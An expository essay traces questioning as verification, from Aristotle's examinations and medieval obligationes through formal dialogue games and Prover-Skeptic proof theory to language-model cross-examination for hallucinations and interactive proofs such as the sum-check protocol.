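The fallacy of many questions is especially dangerous when the rules demand a yes or a no. In Aristotle's example, the questioner asks whether a collection of good and bad things is good or bad. An examiner might similarly ask a doctor whether honey and hemlock are wholesome. If the doctor says yes, he has called hemlock wholesome, and if he says no, he seems to have called honey unwholesome. Either answer, or silence, makes him look ignorant of medicine, even though he knows that honey is wholesome and hemlock is poison. He has to point out that these are two questions and answer each separately.

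Aristotle says that each of the thirteen fallacies breaks some part of the definition of refutation. A genuine refutation contradicts what the answerer meant, not just the word he used. It follows necessarily from what he granted, without assuming the point at issue, and it concerns the same respect, relation, manner and time as his thesis. Aristotle does not require the questioner to point out an ambiguity, because the questioner may not have noticed it either. The answerer therefore has to find it, and knowing medicine does not make a doctor good at that. Aristotle says that laymen usually defeat scientists through the fallacy of accident, because the scientists cannot draw the distinctions they need.

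Some arguments are unsuitable for an examination even if nobody can find a fault in them. Aristotle's example is a person who uses Zeno's argument against motion to deny that it is better to take a walk after dinner. A doctor who cannot answer Zeno may still be an expert on digestion. By the calculation above, if experts fail a question as often as pretenders do, the examiner cannot use a failure to tell them apart.

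### Questioning a language model

People who use language models often cannot check the answers, so researchers have tried using another model to question them. The best-known early experiment is by Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, and a recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still uses it as the main example of one model questioning another. The examiner model receives the answering model's claim and writes questions about it. It can then ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds, before deciding whether the claim is correct. In one exchange, a model had claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

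The examiner had no reference material. In two of the three pairings it was the same model as the answerer with different instructions, so it had no additional knowledge. Cohen and colleagues still found that when ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) played both roles, the majority verdict of three examinations caught 76 to 84 percent of false claims on four sets of factual questions. Of the claims rejected this way, 82 to 87 percent were false. Just asking the model whether it was sure caught only 18 to 36 percent of false claims.

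Cohen and colleagues combine these two measures, the share of false claims caught and the share of rejections that were justified, into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Whether a score is good depends on how often the model is wrong, because rejecting every claim scores higher when more claims are false. On the PopQA question set, about 56 percent of GPT-3's claims were false, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored about 72 out of 100. A single examination by GPT-3 scored 72.2. On the LAMA set, only about 20 percent were false, and the examination scored 74.1, while rejecting everything would have scored about 34.

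It is also unclear how much the follow-up questions contributed. Cohen and colleagues report that removing them lowered GPT-3's score on one set from 78.0 to 68.3. But the 78.0 came from the majority verdict of three examinations, and a single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5. Unless the version without follow-up questions also used three examinations, nearly all of the difference came from repeating the examination.

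The method's failures fit Aristotle's account. In a sample that Cohen and colleagues read closely, the answerer had also given false information during the questioning in about 80 percent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices and repeated this when the examiner asked again, though the correct number is six. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has learned many falsehoods that agree with one another. Such a model is as hard to refute as the player who defends a silver Moon, and an examiner with the same false beliefs has no independent fact to use against it. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) likewise concludes that models can recognise false statements if they have enough relevant knowledge.

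Training may make some false beliefs more stable. According to *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), models can memorise facts they have made up. A model that has done this will probably give the same false answer whenever anybody asks. Repeating a question did little to expose persistent errors in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which tested ways of detecting wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, gave about scientists. Two methods, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, look for disagreement among several answers to the same question. They ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 58 and 53 percent of the time, respectively, when guessing would achieve 50. A checker that could read the scientists' profiles achieved 81 percent.

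Different questions might do better than repeated ones. In the same experiments, models could often state the relevant facts separately but still failed on the question that combined them. An examiner who asked for each fact in turn might therefore find a contradiction. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that derives such questions from a model's explanation of its answer. The program breaks the explanation into short statements, combines those that seem related, and writes yes-or-no questions with the answers a consistent model should give. For example, if a model's explanation describes one guest at a charity dinner as donating items but the other as the one "giving", the program generates a question about whether donating items implies giving them.

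Human raters gave top marks to 18 of the 40 questions (45.0 percent) produced by the program's best version, compared with 23 of the 60 (38.3 percent) that a language model wrote unaided. To get top marks, a question had to be capable of revealing a contradiction and come with the right expected answer. The test was small, with only 20 starting questions. Villa and colleagues measured only the quality of the questions, not how many factual errors they would expose.

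More questioning can make an examiner less accurate. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted five errors in each of 30 computer programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. In one reading, the model found an average of 2.6 of the five errors and raised 5.2 false alarms. In another version, it asked questions about the text, and a second reviewer session then read the text again along with the answers. Errors found rose to 3.0, but false alarms rose to 8.5, and the F1 score fell from 37.6 to 30.3.

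The questions probably did not cause the decline, because a second reading without any questions or answers scored only 26.3. Song attributes it to pressure to find new errors when few remained that the model could detect. Some reviewers also began criticising the answers instead of the text. The answers could add little, since they came from a separate session that had seen only the text and the questions. Reviewers who saw the questions without the answers did about as well, scoring 29.3. An answerer who knew why the author had written the text that way might have helped more.

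A model that passes an exam may also understand less than a person who passes the same one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that exams work for people because human misunderstandings follow a limited number of patterns. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, they can still answer those few questions correctly.

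Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40 percent of the time when asked to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were shown. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. The 70 percent in the calculation above was a guess about human pretenders, so an examiner needs a separate figure for machines. If she asked only for definitions, these models would look almost as good as her experts.

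## Rules that bind the answerer, and when winning amounts to proof

Laches could have escaped his contradiction by taking back one of his answers. Medieval logicians wrote about a kind of disputation, the *obligatio*, in which the answerer had to stand by everything he had said. He agreed to defend an opening statement that both sides usually knew to be false, such as "You are in Rome", said to somebody in Oxford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, logicians used these disputations to work out what a coherent defence requires, not to settle whether the opening statement was true.

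Treatises on the subject survive from the thirteenth century onwards. But Uckelman (2012) reports in *Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as Formal Dialogue Systems* that nobody has found a record of an actual disputation of this kind, and that historians still disagree about what such disputations were for.

### Burley's rules

Walter Burley wrote the standard treatise in about 1302. In the most common form of the game, called *positio*, the questioner lays down a statement, the *positum*, which the answerer may accept or refuse. If he accepts it, the questioner puts forward further statements one at a time. The answerer grants, denies or doubts each of them until the questioner calls "Time's up". He has answered well if he has kept to these rules:

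- Grant the positum whenever the questioner puts it forward.
- Grant whatever follows from the positum and your earlier answers.
- Deny whatever is incompatible with the positum and your earlier answers.
- Answer everything else according to the facts. Grant what you know to be true, deny what you know to be false, and doubt the rest.

A denial counts as granting the opposite. If the positum is "Plato is running", the answerer must grant "Plato is moving" and deny "Plato is sitting". "Socrates is running" has no logical connection with the positum, so the answer depends on what Socrates is actually doing.

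Suppose now that the answerer is in Oxford and is not a bishop. The disputation goes as follows:

1. The questioner lays down "You are in Rome." This is false but possible, and the answerer accepts it.
2. The questioner puts forward "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop." This neither follows from the positum nor conflicts with it, so the answerer goes by the facts. He is not in Rome, so the statement is true and he grants it.
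3. The questioner puts forward "You are a bishop." This follows from the two statements he has already granted, so he must grant it too.

The supposition that the answerer is in Rome does not imply that he is a bishop. He is forced to that conclusion because he answers the second statement as a man in Oxford and then has to combine it with the supposition that he is in Rome. Burley knew that the same moves work for other falsehoods, and he stated as a useful rule that from a false but possible positum, the questioner can prove any falsehood compatible with it.

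The order of the statements matters. If the questioner had begun with "You are a bishop", the answerer would have denied it as irrelevant and false. He would then have had to deny "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", because it conflicts with being in Rome and not being a bishop. Both of his answers would have been reversed.

Burley's rules guarantee consistency if the positum is possible. Granting what follows from earlier answers cannot introduce a contradiction, and if a statement neither follows from them nor conflicts with them, the answerer can safely add either it or its opposite. A perfect reasoner will therefore never contradict himself, but the questioner can still lead him from one falsehood to almost any other. Liars face the same difficulty outside the game. If a suspect falsely claims he was at home all evening, then truthfully admits that his car arrived at the station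 at nine, he has to say that somebody else drove it.

### Two attempts to change the rules

Richard Kilvington, writing a little later, thought that a questioner should not be able to force arbitrary falsehoods on an answerer, and that the order of the statements should not matter. He proposed that the answerer should grant only those falsehoods that would be true if the positum were true. In his example, the positum is again "You are in Rome", and the questioner says that "You are in Rome" and "You are a bishop" are alike in truth value. Both are in fact false, so Burley's answerer agrees and soon has to grant that he is a bishop. Kilvington's answerer imagines that he is in Rome. He would still not be a bishop, so he denies that the two statements are alike.

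Roger Swyneshed, in the 1330s, kept to logical relations but compared each new statement with the positum alone and ignored the earlier answers. The order then makes no difference, but the answers may contradict one another. The three sets of rules give these results for the disputation about Rome:

| Statement | Burley | Kilvington | Swyneshed |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are in Rome. | Grant | Grant | Grant |
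| You are not in Rome or you are a bishop. | Grant | Deny | Grant |
| You are a bishop. | Grant | Deny | Deny |

Swyneshed's answerer has granted an "or" statement while rejecting both halves of it. Swyneshed accepted this openly, insisting only that the answerer never grant anything that contradicts the positum. But if an answerer can follow the rules and still contradict himself, a questioner cannot use a contradiction to show that he has made a mistake.

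Kilvington's rule is closer to how people ordinarily reason about suppositions, but it requires the two sides to agree on what else would be true. The answerer would probably not be a bishop in Rome, but he cannot work out by logic whether he would be a pilgrim. Later authors mostly rejected Kilvington's approach, and although Swyneshed had some followers, Burley's rules prevailed by the end of the fourteenth century.

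### Keeping a public record

Charles Hamblin cited *obligationes* as an inspiration for the dialogue games in his book *Fallacies* (1970). Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, describes one of these games, in which two players, White and Black, take turns. Each has a commitment store, a public list of statements that he can add to or remove from. He is committed to what he says and what he accepts from the other player. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, points out that a defendant in court can be committed to his innocence in this sense even if he knows he is guilty.

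Most of the later systems that Prakken reviews use similar moves:

| Move | Effect on the speaker's store | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim A | Adds A | Challenge A, concede A, or claim the opposite |
| Ask whether A | None | Claim A, claim the opposite, or decline to commit |
| Challenge A ("Why A?") | None | Give a reason for A, or retract A |
| Give B as a reason for A | Adds B | Challenge B or concede B |
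| Concede A | Adds A | None needed |
| Retract A | Removes A | None needed |

Hamblin also included a demand to "resolve" a contradiction. If White has committed himself to both A and its opposite, Black can require him to clarify his position. Socrates brought Laches to the same point, but here both players can see the contradiction in the record.

In Prakken's running example, Paul claims his car is safe and, when Olga asks why, says it has an airbag. Olga concedes the airbag but claims the car is not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags inflating without cause. Paul concedes that the papers say this but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga points out that the car has a very high top speed, and Paul retracts his claim. He has lost, but the car may still be safe. Another owner might have replied that nobody has to drive at top speed.

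Olga's "why" makes Paul look for reasons behind his claim. Socrates more often asked what followed from a claim, and Caminada, in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, proposes a separate "but then" move for this. In his example, a speaker predicts a lasting tax cut. The speaker then refutes himself by agreeing that a tax cut will cause a budget deficit, that a deficit will bring a fine from the European Union, and that the fine will leave no money for a tax cut. In another version, the speaker rejects the second step, arguing that France and Germany have deficits too and that the EU is unlikely to enforce a rule against them. The move gives the answerer the burden of finding such an exception.

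### What later systems changed

In 1979 Jim Mackenzie published a system in which silence counts as consent. When White makes a claim, it enters both players' stores of commitments, and Black can remove it from his own only by challenging it. Mackenzie also extended the demand for resolution. If Black challenges a statement that follows in one step from his own commitments, White can require him either to accept it or to withdraw one of those commitments. The rule is limited to one step because people do not see every remote consequence of what they say. Another rule prevents circular arguments by barring White from supporting q with p if he has already supported p with q and Black has challenged both.

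Mackenzie did not say who wins or when the game ends, and his players can change the subject almost whenever they like. His approach also has trouble with disputes about logic. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) examines a descendant of his system whose players may not withdraw or challenge basic logical principles. One such principle is that "A or B" and "not A" together imply B, the inference that made Burley's answerer grant that he was a bishop. Some logicians reject this principle, but the rules let them challenge it only if it is not a principle of logic, which is the point in dispute.

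Walton and Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), distinguish between assertions and concessions. A player must defend his assertions if challenged, but not his concessions, which the other player can still use as premises against him. Olga would not have to prove that the car has an airbag, since she only conceded it. Walton and Krabbe also require each player to respond to every claim and argument in the other's last turn, which makes it harder to evade a question. A player whose commitments imply something the other has asserted must accept it or withdraw one of those commitments.

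Prakken finds that these rules fit ordinary arguments badly. When Paul infers that his car is safe because it has an airbag, he is probably assuming that cars with airbags are usually safe. Walton and Krabbe's logic turns this into "if the car has an airbag, it is safe", with no exceptions. Olga has conceded that the car has an airbag, so if she accepts the conditional, she must also accept that the car is safe. She cannot agree that cars with airbags are usually safe and still argue that this one is an exception.

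### When may the answerer take something back?

If players may retract anything at any time without penalty, they can forever defend any thesis that doesn't contradict itself. When Socrates shows Laches that his definition of courage conflicts with his other answers, Laches can withdraw the statement that foolish endurance is harmful. When Socrates constructs another argument, Laches can withdraw one of its premises. The defender of a silver Moon could do the same.

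If nobody may retract anything, the pupil who correctly placed the double square on the diagonal, but thought the diagonal was three feet long, would lose even if he noticed his mistake. His thesis would still be true. This rule gives the questioner a reason to ask confusing questions in the hope of a slip. It also gives an honest answerer a reason to concede as little as possible, which deprives the questioner of the premises he needs.

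Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, notes that frequent retractions at critical points can disrupt a discussion, but also that a dispute ends only when somebody gives up a doubt or an opinion. A person who never does so, even when faced with cogent arguments, is hardly reasonable. One solution Krabbe discusses is to let the rules for retraction vary with the type of dialogue and the type of commitment.

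In Walton and Krabbe's system, roughly, a player who retracts his main assertion loses, but one who retracts a concession can continue. He must retract enough that the conceded statement no longer follows from what he keeps. The pupil could not withdraw "the diagonal is three feet long" while still maintaining that a diagonal is one and a half times as long as the side. A stubborn answerer can still retract one concession after another, but the audience can see what he has given up to save his thesis and may decide that the thesis is not worth it.

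If challenges are unlimited, the questioner can avoid defeat in a similar way. White claims p, Black asks why, White gives q as a reason, Black asks why q, and so on. Prakken mentions two remedies. The players can agree at the start on a body of knowledge that nobody may dispute, or a third party can require the challenger to argue for his doubt.

### Lorenzen's game and the winning strategy

Paul Lorenzen's dialogical logic, first proposed in 1958, has much stricter rules. The proponent asserts a statement and the opponent attacks it. The permitted attacks and defences depend only on the logical word that holds the statement together:

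| Statement | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ask for A or ask for B, as the attacker chooses | Assert the half that the attacker asked for |
| A or B | Ask which | Assert A or assert B, as the defender chooses |
| If A, then B | Assert A | Assert B |
| Not A | Assert A | None |

Piecha lists further restrictions in *Dialogical Logic* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The proponent may assert a simple statement, one with no logical words in it, only if the opponent has already asserted it. A player may answer each attack only once, and when several attacks are unanswered, may answer only the latest. The opponent may attack each of the proponent's assertions only once. A player who has no move left loses.

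The restriction on simple statements prevents the proponent from appealing to facts about the world. He can use only what the opponent has given him, as the questioner did in the Greek game. If he can always win under this restriction, his statement must be true because of its logical form.

A proponent can lose even when his statement is valid, meaning that its form makes it true whatever the facts. An example is "Either it is not raining, or if it is raining, then it is raining." The opponent asks which half the proponent will defend. If the proponent chooses "It is not raining", the opponent attacks by asserting "It is raining." The proponent then loses, because there is no defence against an attack on a "not" statement, he cannot attack a simple statement, and he may not go back and choose the other half.

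He should have chosen "If it is raining, then it is raining." The opponent can attack this only by asserting that it is raining. The proponent then repeats that assertion, and the opponent has no further move.

The proponent can also win with an invalid statement. Suppose he asserts "It is raining, and if it is raining, then it is raining," which is false on a dry day. If the opponent carelessly asks for the second half, the proponent wins as before. If the opponent asks for the first half, the proponent cannot reply, because the opponent has not said that it is raining.

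We therefore cannot tell from a single game whether a statement is valid. We need to know whether the proponent has a winning strategy. In the inference about the bishop, for example, the proponent asserts, "If you are not in Rome or you are a bishop, then if you are in Rome, you are a bishop."

1. The opponent attacks by asserting "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop."
2. The proponent defends with "If you are in Rome, you are a bishop."
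3. The opponent attacks this by asserting "You are in Rome."
4. The proponent now attacks the opponent's "or" statement by asking which half he will defend.

If the opponent answers "You are not in Rome", the proponent attacks with "You are in Rome". The opponent has already asserted this himself, and he has no defence against the attack. If he answers "You are a bishop", the proponent repeats it to complete his own defence. The opponent has no other moves, so the proponent wins either way.

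Under these rules, the proponent has a winning strategy for a formula exactly when the formula is provable in intuitionistic logic, which is stricter than the usual logic and does not accept "A or not A" as a general law. In 1985 Walter Felscher gave procedures for turning any winning strategy into a formal proof and any proof into a winning strategy.

To get classical logic, we let the proponent return to earlier attacks and answer them again. He can then win with "It is raining or it is not raining." He first chooses "It is not raining", the opponent replies that it is raining, and the proponent goes back and chooses "It is raining", which he may now say. The same rule would have let him recover from his bad choice in the first example. For this game too, it is a theorem that the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is provable in classical logic.

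What counts as proof therefore depends partly on whether a player may change his answer. Piecha notes that dialogues cannot by themselves justify intuitionistic logic, since a small change in the rules produces classical logic instead. Someone who prefers one logic must argue separately for its rules.

### Hintikka's game and the facts

Jaakko Hintikka's game-theoretical semantics uses a similar game to define truth rather than validity. One player defends a sentence about a particular situation whose facts are fixed, and the other attacks it. The defender chooses which half of an "or" sentence to continue with, and the attacker chooses for an "and" sentence. A "not" makes them swap roles. If the sentence says that something exists, the defender must pick an example, and if it says that everything has some property, the attacker picks a case to test. When they reach a simple statement, the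 defender wins if the facts make it true.

In this game, the original defender has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true in that situation. If our answerer is in Oxford, he can win when defending "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop." He chooses "You are not in Rome", the players exchange roles, and his rival must defend "You are in Rome", which is false. He would lose if he chose "You are a bishop", but the sentence would still be true. In Lorenzen's game he has no winning strategy for this sentence, because it is not true by its form and he cannot appeal to where he is.

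Hintikka's rules favour truth under perfect play, but a player may not know what perfect play is. Consider the claim that for every whole number there is a larger prime. If the attacker picks 100, the defender can win by answering 101, but this is no evidence that he could answer every number. To be sure of winning, he can multiply all the whole numbers from one to the attacker's number, add one, and choose a prime factor of the result. Dividing the result by any number from two to the attacker's number leaves a remainder of one, so the prime must be larger. Once he can explain why this always works, he has proved the claim.

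### Prover and Skeptic

In *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, Dutilh Novaes argues that a mathematical proof is what remains of a conversation between two imagined characters, Prover and Skeptic. Prover tries to establish a conclusion, and Skeptic has three moves: granting premises for the sake of argument, offering a counterexample to a step, or asking for an explanation of an unclear step. If no step has a counterexample, Prover has a winning strategy, because nothing Skeptic brings up can defeat the argument.

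Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *The Prover–Skeptic Dialogues*, argues that Lorenzen's and Hintikka's games do not give a satisfactory philosophical account of deduction, partly because their players merely compete, so it is unclear why anybody should care about winning. Her Prover and Skeptic have opposite tasks but also want to find out what follows from the premises and why. Suppose Prover gets Skeptic to grant the basic axioms of number theory and then immediately announces Fermat's Last Theorem. This step has no counterexample, since the theorem is true, but nobody would learn anything from it. Skeptic's requests for explanation make Prover break the argument into steps that a reader can follow.

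On this account, Skeptic gradually stopped appearing as a separate speaker. Socrates questioned the slave boy aloud, while Euclid wrote proofs that answered objections in advance. An author who checks each step for counterexamples and gaps plays both parts.

French, in *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism*, shows for a small part of logic how one person can do this. In his example, with sentences in place of letters, Penelope (Prover) claims that if the river floods, the school shuts. Scott (Skeptic) grants that a flood closes the bridge and that closing the bridge shuts the school. He also grants that the river has flooded, and asks how it follows that the school shuts. She says it does if he grants that the bridge is closed. He asks why he should, and she replies that this follows from the flood. When he asks why he should grant the flood, she reminds him that he already has. Prover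 has a winning strategy in this game exactly when the conclusion is provable from the premises. French also proves that the form of Prover's claim determines what Skeptic must ask, so Prover can supply the questions herself.

But French's proof covers only statements built with "if". In mathematics generally, finding a counterexample can take great ingenuity. Bryson's principle about things that are greater and less than a circle looked sound, and an author who believed it would not have thought of the exception while playing his own Skeptic. Other people are still needed to find such exceptions. This fits the suggestion in Dutilh Novaes (2020), *A Dialogical Account of Proofs in Mathematical Practice*, that real mathematicians can take the parts of Prover and Skeptic. The paper also discusses peer review and collaboration.

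A commenter on Dutilh Novaes's blog post summarising her theory asked whether the theory concerned the origin of proof or its nature. If proofs began as debates, this might tell us little about proofs today. If the theory is about their nature, it seems false that a proof literally is a dialogue, and the claim that it helps to think of it as one seems weak. Dutilh Novaes replied that origins influence what a thing becomes, and that a proof both "is and is not a dialogue". It no longer has two active speakers, but it still addresses an audience and has to withstand objections. This reasonably describes how people write proofs, but it does not show that an argument is valid *because* it would survive a dialogue. Someone could accept everything she says about mathematicians and still think that validity does not depend on them.

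French also concludes that different norms of dialogue can make different logics correct, because what Skeptic should accept depends on what the participants want to know. In 1905, for example, Gerhard Hessenberg derived Desargues' principle in geometry by using Pappus' principle three times. A mathematician who wants to know how often a proof relies on an assumption may refuse to treat three uses as one, and this leads to a different logic. Logicians who think there is a single correct answer about what follows from what would see French's conclusion as a reason to doubt that dialogues explain logic.

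In *Catarina Dutilh Novaes*, a review of her book, Peregrin (2022) finds the case for the dialogical roots of deduction persuasive but disputes her criticism of the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. He thinks she misreads them as saying that humans evolved to argue impartially. On his reading, they say that people evolved to defend their own views no matter what and to look for flaws in other people's defences. Impartial argument, on this account, can arise as a by-product when these two abilities interact.

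If Peregrin's reading describes people correctly, Prover and Skeptic may need less goodwill than Dutilh Novaes attributes to them. A rule that lets Skeptic demand smaller steps would stop even a selfish Prover from jumping straight to Fermat's Last Theorem. But a selfish Skeptic could keep demanding smaller steps forever, so Skeptic must be willing to admit that a step is clear, or someone else must decide when he has asked enough.

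## Random questions to an answerer who cannot be trusted

A Skeptic looking for counterexamples may need a lot of ingenuity, but the questioner in an interactive proof needs only to toss coins and do some arithmetic. This is so even though the answerer may have unlimited computing power and every reason to lie. Goldwasser and colleagues and the mathematician László Babai independently proposed the idea in 1985. Complexity theorists call the questioner the verifier and the answerer the prover.

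One of Goldwasser and colleagues' examples works as follows with small numbers. If we square a number that shares no factor with 15 and divide by 15, the remainder is always 1 or 4. Suppose a prover claims that the remainder is never 2, and the verifier wants to test this without checking all the squares. She picks such a number at random, squares it and secretly tosses a coin. On heads, she sends the prover the remainder of the square. On tails, she doubles the square and sends the remainder of the result. The prover must then say whether the coin landed heads or tails.

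Because his claim is true, he can always tell how the coin fell from the number she sends, which is 1 or 4 for heads and 2 or 8 for tails. If he had falsely claimed that the remainder is never 4, she would have multiplied by 4 on tails. She would then have sent 1 or 4 with equal probability whichever way the coin fell, and he could only have guessed. His chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would have been about one in a million.

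For 15, anyone can check the squares directly. Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no efficient way to do this for a very large number whose factors are unknown. The verifier may know much less about squares than the prover, but she knows the answer to her own question because she tossed the coin. She can therefore create a fact that every expert must know, instead of having to find one as Aristotle's examiner did.

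If a verifier follows a fixed procedure, such as using the same sequence of heads and tails every time, a prover who knows it can work out everything she will ask. He could write out the whole conversation in advance, and she would learn as much from reading it as from questioning him. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, point out that a verifier who tosses no coins does not need two-way communication. She can check only claims that have a short written proof, a class complexity theorists call NP.

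### Following a lie through the sum-check protocol

Lund and colleagues developed a technique that led to the sum-check protocol, which tests a claim about the total of a formula's values. Georgetown University's *Lecture 3* sets it out round by round. Take the formula

g(x, y) = xy + x

where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the total is 3. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101, and 105 counts as 4. Since 101 is prime, two different straight lines still meet at most once.

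An honest prover and the verifier proceed as follows:

1. The prover claims that the total is 3.
2. He leaves x open, writes X for it, and adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1. This gives X + 2X, so he sends 3X.
3. The verifier puts 0 and 1 into 3X and gets 0 + 3 = 3, as claimed. She then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and tells him. At X = 5 his line gives 15, and this is the new claim to test.
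4. The prover puts 5 in place of x, leaves y open, and sends 5Y + 5.
5. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 10 = 15, as claimed. She picks a second random number, say 20, where his line gives 105, or 4. She works out g(5, 20) herself, also gets 4, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims the total is 4. He cannot send 3X, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. He might send 2X + 1, whose values are 1 and 3. This passes the first check, but it agrees with 3X only at X = 1. If the verifier happens to pick 1, both lines give 3, so the prover can tell the truth from then on and win.

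If the verifier picks 5, his line gives 11 instead of the correct value, 15, so he now has to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. He can't send the true line, 5Y + 5, because its values add up to 15. He could send 3Y + 4, whose values are 4 and 7. This line meets the true one only at Y = 50, where both give 53. If the verifier then picks 20, his line gives 64, but she calculates that g(5, 20) is 4 and rejects the claim.

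The prover therefore has at most 1 chance in 101 of escaping in the first round and, if he fails, at most 1 in 101 of escaping in the second. His total chance is at most 2/101, or about 2 percent. For a formula with ℓ variables, none raised to a higher power than d, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the same reasoning gives

chance of accepting a false total ≤ ℓ × d / p

The verifier must reject any message whose degree is higher than d. In the example she accepts only straight lines, because a curve could meet the true line in several places.

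The verifier must also choose each number after the prover has sent his message. If he had known that the first number would be 5, he could have sent 59X + 23. Its values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 82, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101, matching his false claim. At X = 5 it gives 318, or 15 modulo 101, which is the correct value, so he could have answered honestly for the rest of the exchange and still won.

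Four numbers can be added directly, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 values, too many to add. The verifier can test their total with 100 short rounds and one evaluation of the formula. A prime of 101 would be too small here, but with a prime near 10^18, and no variable raised to a power higher than 3, a false claim would succeed about 3 times in 10^16. The prime should also be larger than any possible total, because claims of 104 and 3 are the same modulo 101.

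Sum-check is much stronger than the random checks of the conference timetable, which usually missed a single violated requirement among a hundred. It can expose an error in just one of 10^30 values, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. The prover has to make another false statement to hide the first, and he very probably has to keep doing so until he makes one that the verifier can check herself.

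### How much one prover can prove

Many claims can be restated as claims about totals. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not A" becomes 1 − a, "A and B" becomes a × b, and "A or B" can be rewritten using "not" and "and". Adding up the resulting formula's values for every combination of 0s and 1s counts the combinations that make the original statement true. A prover who wants to show that a problem has no solution can therefore try to convince the verifier that the total is 0.

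Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* illustrates why this matters with a fable. King Arthur's knights have been stabbing their neighbours with forks, so he orders the magician Merlin to find a seating plan in which everyone gets on with the people beside him. Merlin could simply show Arthur such a plan if there were one, but there is none, and he knows no short proof of that. Arthur has no time to check every arrangement and does not trust Merlin, so he locks him in a cave. Centuries later, on 13 December 1989, Merlin receives an e-mail from Lund and colleagues with a protocol he can use to convince the king.

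The e-mail was real. Theorists had generally believed that interactive proofs could establish little more than written ones, and Babai had thought that claims like Merlin's were probably out of reach. Less than two weeks later, on 26 December, Adi Shamir announced that he had extended the method to determine the exact power of interactive proofs. His *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir 1992) proves that the problems with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes.

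One half of this theorem was already known. A computer can go through all possible conversations one at a time, reusing its memory, and calculate the best prover's chance of success, so nothing outside PSPACE has an interactive proof. For the other half, Shamir had to handle statements that alternate between "there is" and "for every". He took the polynomial's results for a variable's two possible values, and added them for "there is" or multiplied them for "for every". But each multiplication can double the polynomial's degree, which soon makes it too long to send. He avoided this by regularly renaming the variables so that none goes through more than two multiplications.

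PSPACE includes the question of who has a winning strategy in a game of limited length, so by Shamir's theorem a prover can convince a verifier that he has a winning strategy without facing a perfect opponent. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, call it remarkable that a player who moves at random can replace the opponent. The players first have to translate the game into polynomials, because an opponent who moved at random in the original game would usually miss a winning reply if there were only one.

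The method can also test a computer program that nobody trusts. Lund and colleagues' original protocol is about the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. If the table records which boys and girls in a group like each other, the permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone off with someone they like. Computing it is extremely hard for large tables. A verifier can put the protocol's questions to the program, which then has to give the permanents of smaller and smaller tables. She will learn, with high confidence, either that its original answer was right or that it gets some permanent wrong. As in an elenchus, most of the evidence against the program comes from its own answers, but she can check the last answer without it.

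### Two provers in separate rooms

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, added a second prover. The two provers are on the same side, unlike the rivals in AI debate, and can agree on a plan beforehand, but they cannot communicate once questioning starts. Ben-Or and colleagues compare them to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and whom an interrogator questions in separate rooms. The suspects may have agreed where they had dinner, but perhaps not who paid or who sat nearer the door.

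Babai and colleagues describe a simple way to use the second prover. The verifier puts all her questions to the first prover, then picks one at random and puts it to the second. The second prover doesn't know what else she has asked, so his answer depends only on that question, as if he read it from a fixed table. If the first prover departs from that table on even one of twenty questions, the verifier has at least a 1 in 20 chance of noticing. If he has to depart from it in each of 200 repetitions, his chance of never being caught is about 1 in 28,000.

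Adding a second prover thus has the same effect as a strict rule against changing answers. A single prover can adapt each answer to what the verifier has already asked, as the defender of a silver Moon did, but two separated provers have to settle their answers in advance. Ben-Or and colleagues also showed that a third or fourth prover adds no power.

Babai and colleagues proved that two provers can establish exactly the claims in NEXP, a result usually written MIP = NEXP. A computer could check a written proof of any such claim, but the proof may be exponentially long. For example, a claim a hundred symbols long might need a proof of 2^100 symbols. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it is larger. Some problems in NEXP provably have no fast solution on an ordinary computer that makes no random choices.

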